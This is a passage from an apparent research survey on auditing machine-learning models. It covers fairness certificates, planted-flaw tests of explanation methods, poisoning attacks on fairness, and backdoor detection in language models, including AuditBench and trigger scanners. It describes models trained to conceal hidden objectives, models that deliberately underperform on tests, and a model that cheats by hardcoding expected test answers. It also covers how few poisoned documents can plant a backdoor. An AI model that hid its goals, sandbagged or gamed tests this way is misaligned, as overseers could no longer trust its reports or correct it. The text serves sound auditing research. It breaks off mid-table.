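The company still knows who the 2,000 candidates are, so it can treat them all fairly and keep discriminating against everyone else. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well the candidates represent the people the model judges. A stronger protocol would have the company run its model on encrypted cases that it can't read. This removes the need for an agreed set of candidates, but it takes much more computation and often requires changes to the model.

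### Proofs that the company used the right model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In an audit, the company could commit to its model's weights by publishing a digest of them, then prove that each answer came from those weights without revealing them. The company could not produce a valid proof for a falsified answer, so the auditor would not need check cases.

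Godinot and colleagues list several systems of this type. One proves that a company followed a fair training procedure for decision trees, another supports audits in which the auditor sees neither the model nor the data, and a third certifies fairness on the data a model receives after deployment. They warn that these systems need the company's active cooperation and may take a lot of computation, though they give no figures. Goldwasser and colleagues noted the same about proofs of honest training.

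A proof also covers only the statement being proved. If a lender proves that its committed model has a gap of 0.03 on a dataset, the auditor still has to ask who chose the dataset and whether the same model makes decisions about customers. Certificates for data received during deployment address the second question most directly. Another approach is to run the audit on secure hardware, but the auditor must then trust the hardware's manufacturer.

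In 2024, Godinot and colleagues concluded from their theorem and experiments that regulators should either require certificates of this kind or obtain more than black-box access. White-box access would address the lookup list more directly, if the auditor can confirm that the code it reads is the code that serves customers.

### Fresh samples after deployment

The most direct defence against a changed model is to audit it again with new applicants. The company can keep its answers the same for the 150 applicants in the first audit, but it has no earlier answers for someone who applies six months later.

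Large changes are easy to detect this way. If the gap has risen from 0.1 to 0.7, a random sample of 50 recent applicants from each group would measure it to within about 0.14. Small changes need much larger samples. To measure a gap to within 0.05 when approval rates are near 50%, the auditor needs about 750 people from each group, and needs a new sample of similar size every time it returns. The bound of Verma and colleagues applies to a single audit, so it can't be used to decide how often to return. They leave repeated audits and monitoring after deployment to future work.

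The auditor also needs a reliable source of real decisions. If the company supplies the records, it can choose or falsify them just as it could in the first audit. If the auditor sends new queries, the company may recognise them, as Meta reportedly did with searches by Japanese regulators. Applicants could report the decisions they received, or the auditor could submit cases through ordinary customer accounts. Both take more work than using an official audit interface, and applicants who volunteer may not be typical.

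## Tests of explanations and fairness measures on classifiers with a planted flaw

The companies in the previous two sections knew what they were hiding. A company can also deploy a flawed model without knowing it, because an outsider poisoned the training data or because the model learned an unintended shortcut. The question then is whether the available tools can reveal the flaw.

Planted-flaw tests directly measure whether an explanation or fairness measure detects a known defect. The experimenter trains one model with the defect and one sound model, then applies the same method to both. Without the sound model, a method that flagged every model would appear perfect.

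### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on image classifiers with planted shortcuts in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Real models learn them too. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

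Their models performed three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and identifying a dog's breed. The planted signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand task, for example, they added the signal to every training radiograph in the pre-puberty class, so a model could identify that class without using the bones.

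They then tested whether a model had the flaw by adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes and counting how many moved to the class linked with that signal. They called a model flawed if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every signal and every class.

Four of the methods they tested were feature attributions. Two were the gradient map and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass. To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the main results for the hand radiographs:

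| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: flawed model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: sound model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Unknown tag: flawed model against sound model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
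| Known blur: flawed model on blurred images, against a map of the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

An auditor who suspects the tag and looks at tagged images will see the maps highlight it whether or not the model uses it, though somewhat less strongly when it doesn't. For dog breeds, the sound model's gradient maps even matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the flawed model's did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to investigate. It is more conclusive to add the tag to other images and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their own models.

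The maps did not reveal the blur even to an auditor who knew about it. On all three tasks, no method scored above 0.35.

The figures for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. If the flawed and sound models gave nearly identical maps for untagged images, the auditor would have no warning. Guided Backpropagation comes close to this, but the other three methods have similarity scores below 0.4, so their maps differed. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods give no sign of an unknown tag. The similarity scores alone don't establish this, but it is plausible, because two sound models can also produce different maps, and nothing in a map of an untagged image points to a tag.

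They also tested a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how much an output depends on a concept the auditor chooses. The auditor collects images that show the concept, such as radiographs with a tag, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish them from other images by the network's internal activations. The classifier gives a direction in the space of activations that represents the concept. TCAV then measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score for a class.

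TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the auditor tested for them, but not the blur, and it gave no false alarm for the sound model. When the auditor tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for flawed and sound models did not differ significantly. A related tool searches for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, which could spare the auditor from guessing. Its segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it failed on the stripes and the blur.

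The last method, influence functions, estimates which training examples affected a prediction most. When the flawed model classified a tagged image, the most influential examples were more often tagged too. An auditor would notice this only after choosing a tagged image and thinking to look for tags in those examples.

### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw explanations and others saw only the model's predictions. The experimenters warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

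| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Of the explanations tested, only TCAV results led participants to reject the flawed model, and only if they had received a warning.

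The explanations may still have made some people more cautious. Among people who had no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model one point below the sound one, while those who saw no explanation rated both the same. But a one-point difference may not mean much, because people who had a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model one point higher, even though they had less evidence about the models than anyone who saw an explanation.

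The participants included 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people unfamiliar with the subject, but no professional auditors. Specialists might do better, particularly on radiographs.

Together, the experiments and the user study suggest that some explanations can help an auditor who knows what to look for confirm a visible flaw, but that the methods do not reliably reveal unsuspected flaws. The methods mostly failed on the blur, even when the auditor knew to look for it.

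### A trained classifier in place of a human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, question the similarity measures behind part of this conclusion. For a simple task with a planted stripe, they built a perfect artificial explainer, which highlighted the stripe whenever the model relied on it, and another that produced pure noise. On the measure for known signals, the perfect explainer scored 1.000 and the noise explainer 0.965. On the measure for unknown signals, they scored 0.991 and 0.996. The measures therefore barely distinguished the two. Scores in the radiograph experiments varied much more, so the problem may be less severe there.

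Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test, in which a classifier sees only an explanation and has to predict whether the model behind it is flawed:

1. Train 100 flawed models and 100 sound ones, each from a different random starting point.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind and train the classifier on them.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

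An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Information theory gives a reason to think that such a classifier measures how much the explanations reveal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, measures how far apart the distributions of explanations from flawed and sound models are. The lowest average error that any classifier can achieve, in bits, is 1 − D. D is 0 when the two distributions are the same, so the classifier can only guess, and 1 when they do not overlap, so it can always be right. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because the error in bits is difficult to estimate reliably.

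The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three signals on two collections of computer-generated shapes:

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier reached at least 98% with Integrated Gradients even for images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would help a person identify the flawed models.

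The results are consistent with those of Adebayo and colleagues. The participants who had no warning did not know what a flawed model's explanations look like, whereas the classifier had learned this from 140 labelled models. Cardozo and colleagues also trained it separately for each signal. Their scores show that the explanations contain information about the flaw, but not that an auditor could extract it without first guessing the flaw. To show that, a classifier trained on models with planted squares would need to recognise models with planted stripes or some other unanticipated flaw.

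An accuracy of 80% would also leave an auditor with many false alarms. If one model in ten has the flaw and the classifier correctly classifies 80% of both flawed and sound models, then out of 100 models it would flag 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only about 31% of its warnings would be correct. Examining several explanations from each model could help, although their errors may be related.

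### Checks that destroy what the model has learned

An explanation should at least change when the model stops working. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. If a saliency map stays the same throughout, it cannot depend on what the network has learned. Another check trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

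The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed as the weights became random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a score for or against the answer. The signs of these scores became essentially random almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But a map of only their sizes still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. An auditor who judged the map by eye could easily accept it as an explanation of a network that had learned nothing.

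These checks probably explain why Guided Backpropagation scored highest on the known hospital tag four years later. The tag has sharp edges, so an edge detector would highlight it whether or not the model relied on it. Guided Backpropagation also matched the tag most closely when the model was sound.

A method that fails a sanity check on one task may still be useful on others. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers still use the checks on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change completely when the weights are randomized and still miss a backdoor in a working model.

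### Looking for a trigger without an example of it

All the attribution methods explain inputs that the auditor already has, so they cannot highlight a backdoor's trigger if none of those inputs contains it. Feature-synthesis tools are designed to avoid this limitation by constructing images that push the model towards a chosen answer, since these images may resemble the trigger.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in an image network with 1,000 categories. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face, and four by a visual style, such as a jaguar pattern over the whole image. The other four were triggered by an everyday object. For example, the network could label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The patch and style triggers worked in 82% to 100% of attempts, and the object triggers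 in 31% to 43%.

The researchers first ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained the patches, an advantage that a real auditor would lack. Most struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector did.

They then showed people the output of nine synthesis tools, including two of their own, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Nine groups of 100 participants each saw images from a different tool, and a tenth group of 100 saw images from all nine. With the best tools, participants beat the 12.5% expected from random guessing, but no tool helped them identify the triggers more than half the time on average, and none worked for the visual styles. Showing images from all nine tools gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

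A real audit would be harder because the auditor would have no list of eight options and would not know which of the 1,000 answers the attacker had chosen. Casper and colleagues also warn that models tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. However, 12 backdoors are a small sample, and a tool that fails on them may still be useful for other faults.

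*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tested LIME and SHAP on synthetic tables, images and text. It found that their explanations tend to justify the model's output after the fact instead of showing how the inputs led to it, particularly when the data contain shortcuts. A proposed correction, which changes features and checks the effect on the output, reduced this tendency by only 1.8% on average.

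### Fairness measures and poisoned groups

Shortcuts often harm some groups more than others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a model's performance can drop sharply for minority groups when the shortcut is missing from new data. A fairness audit might therefore reveal some flaws that explanations miss, including those an outside attacker planted.

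In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested an attack of this kind on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They changed some of one demographic group's training labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding" so that the model would learn to miss the disease in that group. They repeated this for 17 groups defined by sex and age, changing between 5% and 100% of each group's pneumonia labels. They used a public collection of 26,684 X-rays and kept the test labels correct.

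The attack typically made the model worse for the chosen group without significantly affecting its overall performance, which is why Kulkarni and colleagues call it undetectable. An auditor can often detect it by comparing false negative rates, the share of people with pneumonia in each group whom the model misses. An auditor who compared only AUROC, a common summary of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, could miss the problem. When Kulkarni and colleagues changed 75% of the labels for women, the model missed significantly more women with pneumonia, but its AUROC for women did not change significantly.

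Even the right measure can fail if the model worked better for the chosen group than for others before the attack. When half of the labels for patients aged 20 or under were changed, the model's false negative rate for them was still 4 percentage points below the overall rate. When 75% were changed, it was 5 points above. Neither difference was statistically significant. An attacker who changed a share in between could bring the difference close to zero, so the model would look fair while missing more sick patients in the group than before. An auditor could detect the change by comparing the model with an earlier, clean version. With so many labels changed, re-reading a sample of the group's training X-rays should also expose the false ones, although honest labelling errors are common in these collections.

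The auditor needs test data that include the affected group. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the poisoned models on X-rays from two other collections and could still see the harm to women, but not the harm to the youngest patients, because those collections have no children. The test labels must also be correct. If they came from the same poisoned source, the auditor would count many missed cases as correct answers.

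### Why fairness measures miss most backdoors

Unlike an ordinary backdoor, poisoning of this kind changes decisions for a whole group. *BadFair* (2024) reports that conventional backdoors have little effect on fairness because the trigger works on members of every group. Its own attack makes the trigger work on only one group. This required more than adding the trigger to that group's training examples alone, because the backdoor then worked on other groups too. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) poisons the training data to make a model less fair with little effect on its accuracy. A fairness audit has a reasonable chance of detecting an attack like this, because unequal treatment is the attacker's goal.

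A rare trigger is a different matter. Suppose a trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 applications from one group. Even if it reverses the decision every time, it can move the group's approval rate by at most 0.0001. If an auditor checks 200 people from each of two groups and approval rates are near 50%, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random error) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05.

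The standard error is therefore about 500 times as large as the effect of the backdoor. To make the effect twice the standard error, the auditor would need about 200 million people from each group. If the trigger is equally frequent in both groups, an audit set of 400 people has about a 4% chance of containing it at all.

The same audit could detect a large attack on a whole group, but not reliably. If poisoning creates a gap of 0.1 in a previously fair model, an audit of 200 people per group would find a statistically significant gap only about half the time. Auditors also can't tell from a significant gap alone whether an attacker, biased historical data or the company itself caused it.

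### Groups that are easier to attack

A model can treat two groups equally in ordinary use and still leave one of them more exposed to attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that labels everyone in both groups correctly. Members of one group lie closer to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, so an attacker making the same small alteration to each input can change the answer for 70% of that group but only 30% of the other. Neither the accuracy for each group nor the demographic parity gap would reveal this difference.

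Nanda and colleagues measure the difference by choosing a distance τ and comparing the shares of correctly classified people who are further than τ from the boundary. In the example, the shares are 30% and 70%, a difference of 0.4.

Nanda and colleagues estimate this distance for deep networks in two ways. The smallest alteration that an attack finds gives an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. Randomised smoothing gives a lower limit for the smoothed version of the network. They applied both methods to networks that predict a person's age group from a photograph. In one collection of photographs, faces labelled as Black were less robust than others in every network, and faces labelled as Asian tended to be more robust. Results for some age groups varied between networks, so an auditor cannot assume that a pattern in one model will hold in another. Nanda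 and colleagues stress that predicting age from faces is itself a questionable task, which they used only to demonstrate the problem.

The estimates are rough. Nanda and colleagues compared them with exact distances from a simpler, linear model across 151 groups, most of them ordinary image categories. The attacks matched the exact calculation for 125 groups on whether the group was more or less robust than the rest, and smoothing matched it for 101. Random guessing would be right for about 75. An auditor can use attacks to look for exposed groups, but should try several different attacks before concluding that one group is safer than another.

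## Tests of auditing tools on language models with a planted behaviour

Researchers test auditing tools for language models much as they test those for image classifiers, by planting a behaviour, which can take very little data, and checking whether anyone finds it. An auditor has far more places to search for a flaw in a language model, because it can produce any text in reply to any other text, while an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers.

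### How few documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The harmless planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

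The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data and 0.0035% of the smallest models'. Souly and colleagues argue that large models are easier to poison, because a larger collection of web pages gives an attacker more places to insert the same few documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

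An auditor is unlikely to find the poisoned documents by reading samples of the data. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including a poisoned one.

However, the figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour in models that have not yet been trained to be assistants. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives that training, though in a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained further on clean text. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations, need more poisoned data.

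They also planted a more dangerous behaviour, answering harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. They did this during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, so an attacker would need access to the developer's own data, perhaps through a contractor. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

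### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers may allow the second team only to converse with the model, or also let it inspect the model's internal states or search its training data. Success with one kind of access does not show that an auditor with less access could have done the same.

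*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training, and then trained it further to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

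The successful teams had several tools, including the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Inspecting features requires white-box access. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran another game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately scored below their ability on tests.

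Four teams are too few to establish which tool determined whether a team succeeded, especially since each team could combine several. The game is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned a model's planted behaviour can't audit that model again. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can investigate the same model any number of times.

### What AuditBench compares

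Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

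The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it by training the model either on example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The resulting models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used rewritten answers with the revealing parts removed. The stronger method also used the original answers as examples of what to avoid.

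The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, running as an agent. It could always chat with the target model, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool.

Three of the tools change how the investigator prompts the target. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of a reply. Text completion removes the conversation format and has the target continue raw text. In the scaffolded version of each tool, another language model writes varied inputs, runs the target on each and returns all the results to the investigator.

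| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat with prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat with scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat with scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat with scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat with transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat with steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

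The plain prompting tools gave no advantage over chat, while their scaffolded versions were the three best tools in the benchmark. The gain therefore came from automatically generating many varied inputs. The comparison somewhat favours the scaffolded tools, because each run ended after the investigator had written a fixed amount of text, and tool output did not count towards that limit.

User sampling, in which the target model writes user messages, can find a behaviour that ordinary questions miss. An investigator that could only chat with the target rarely discovered its favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, because the investigator had no reason to claim to be one. When made to write user messages, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The investigator then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies.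 With this tool, it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

White-box tools helped much less. Sheshadri and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders and four others:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict.
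- Two kinds of steering add a fixed pattern to the activations while the model writes, one to make its answers more honest and the other to make it reveal its behaviour.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training to hide it. The tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

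The overall ranking of the tools also depends on the easier models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations. One likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text. In the hardest group, which combined conversations with the stronger hiding method, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

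These success rates do not measure how reliable a single finding is, because the investigator had ten guesses and a real auditor would not know which one was right. Every model in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. The best tools count as black-box but need more control than a chat window offers, so an outside auditor would have to ask the provider for that control.

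### Evidence that the investigator fails to use

Some tools in AuditBench produced useful evidence in separate tests but did not improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to several causes.

The investigator never called plain text completion, a good tool, in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding removes much of this problem by choosing the inputs automatically.

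Other tools distracted the investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. This improved detection of some behaviours and worsened it for others. Petri raised the number of runs that detected excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number that detected a strong concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered model often claimed faults it did not have, which led investigators to follow false leads.

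The investigator sometimes missed the planted behaviour even when its tools gave it accurate evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and puzzles and never checked for cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

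These failures may be partly due to using a small model as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. For now, showing in the laboratory that a tool can reveal the right clue is weak evidence that an audit using it will succeed.

### A scanner that looks for triggers

A scanner can avoid part of this gap by returning a suspected trigger that anyone can test. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one at Microsoft for language models whose weights are available. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does, and relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. It works in four steps:

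1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect its output under 510 different settings for generating text. Some of this output may reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Place pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score how the model responds.
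4. Rank the pieces by their scores, and treat the best ones as possible triggers.

The scores in the third step combine three signs of a working trigger. Such a trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. The model gives the trigger little attention when processing the words in the prompt, as if it were processing the trigger separately.

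The scanner can sometimes succeed with only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens (the units of text that language models process) set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive to partial triggers. In some of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoored models mostly behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger, so a scanner can't rely on an inexact trigger working.

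*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them. AI News reports that it outperformed two earlier scanners, one of which works only if the backdoor's behaviour is known in advance.

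Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 13. The false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose ten of the 10,000 models in a public library have a fixed-output backdoor. The scanner would find about nine, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 100 clean models. A user could then test each suspected trigger to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

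Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model offered only through an online interface. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds two more limits, which are triggers that depend on context and triggers whose close variations an attacker has trained the model to ignore.

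A trigger may also be a topic or a situation instead of a fixed string, which makes it less likely to appear in memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to users who express an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This is evidence against the scanner's main assumption, but the test used short outputs and a single setting, so it doesn't measure how the full scanner would perform.

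Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover backdoor triggers, such as the year being 2028, from a model's internal states. They assumed the auditor already knows what the backdoor does and only needs to find what triggers it. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor may be easier to notice when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier, using a model's activations, distinguished triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even though its training examples did not contain the trigger. A provider could run such a monitor on a deployed model. It is less useful to an auditor before deployment, because the backdoor stays inactive unless a test prompt contains the trigger.

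### How the training method changes the result

These tests all use flaws that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Developers usually train a model on many kinds of text at once, while an experimenter often fine-tunes a finished model on a small dataset about a single behaviour. That narrow training can leave obvious traces in the model's activations. Casper and colleagues gave a similar warning about image networks, which tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

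Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects a tool's ability to find a planted behaviour. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models of about one billion weights: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the behaviour should then come mainly from the training method.

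Activation oracles identified the behaviour in an average of 41.1% of attempts across the seven methods of planting it. The rate was only 10.8% when the researchers worked the behaviour into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. The researchers also trained 96 further models, mostly on conversations written by the models that already had the behaviour. The average for these was 16.3%, and it fell to about 6% when the model that wrote the conversations had learned the behaviour by comparing better and worse answers after its original training.

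Which method was hardest to audit depended on the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. Minder and colleagues had earlier found that mixing unrelated text into the training data reliably made a planted behaviour harder to detect. However, in eight comparisons with activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

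*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector that looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The detector separated backdoored models from clean ones without error when all the clean models came from the same training recipe. But it flagged two of six clean models trained with a quarter of the usual step size. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms. However, an auditor who receives a model from a stranger may not know the training recipe, and other variations in the recipe could cause errors that nobody has tested for.

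These results support the objection that a good score on one set of planted flaws may not carry over to others, but they do not prove that natural flaws are always harder to find. AuditBench's models were trained to hide their behaviour, and a model with an accidental flaw would normally lack that training. Even so, the investigator could reliably identify flattery and self-promotion just by chatting, because those behaviours kept appearing in ordinary answers. A natural flaw that appears as often might be easy to find without special tools.

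In a deliberate attack the flaw really is planted, so tests with planted flaws reproduce the threat directly. The difficulty is that an attacker can choose the training method. An attacker who had read *The Model Organism Lottery* might train the final model on conversations from another model, because this requires few resources and made the behaviour harder to find in the paper's experiments.

Access to a clean earlier version of the model can help the auditor a good deal. In experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the strongest results generally came from comparing the altered model's activations with those of the original. Someone who downloads a modified copy of a well-known open model can make that comparison, but an auditor examining a company's own new model often can't, because there may be no earlier version known to be free of the flaw.

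### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

To test tools on natural behaviour, researchers need another way to establish the right answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by editing the input and measuring how the model's answers changed. In one case, Gemma 3, an open Google model, explained a short program and, in 26 of 30 answers, misstated the range of numbers that one of the program's functions could produce. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

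A good explanation of a mistake should help someone predict the effect of a given edit. The researchers therefore used an AI agent to find thousands of odd behaviours, mostly in replies to real user prompts, and to test possible causes. They turned the results into claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and as false if it was at most 15.

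Another language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. The table shows the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3. AUROC is here the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

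| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
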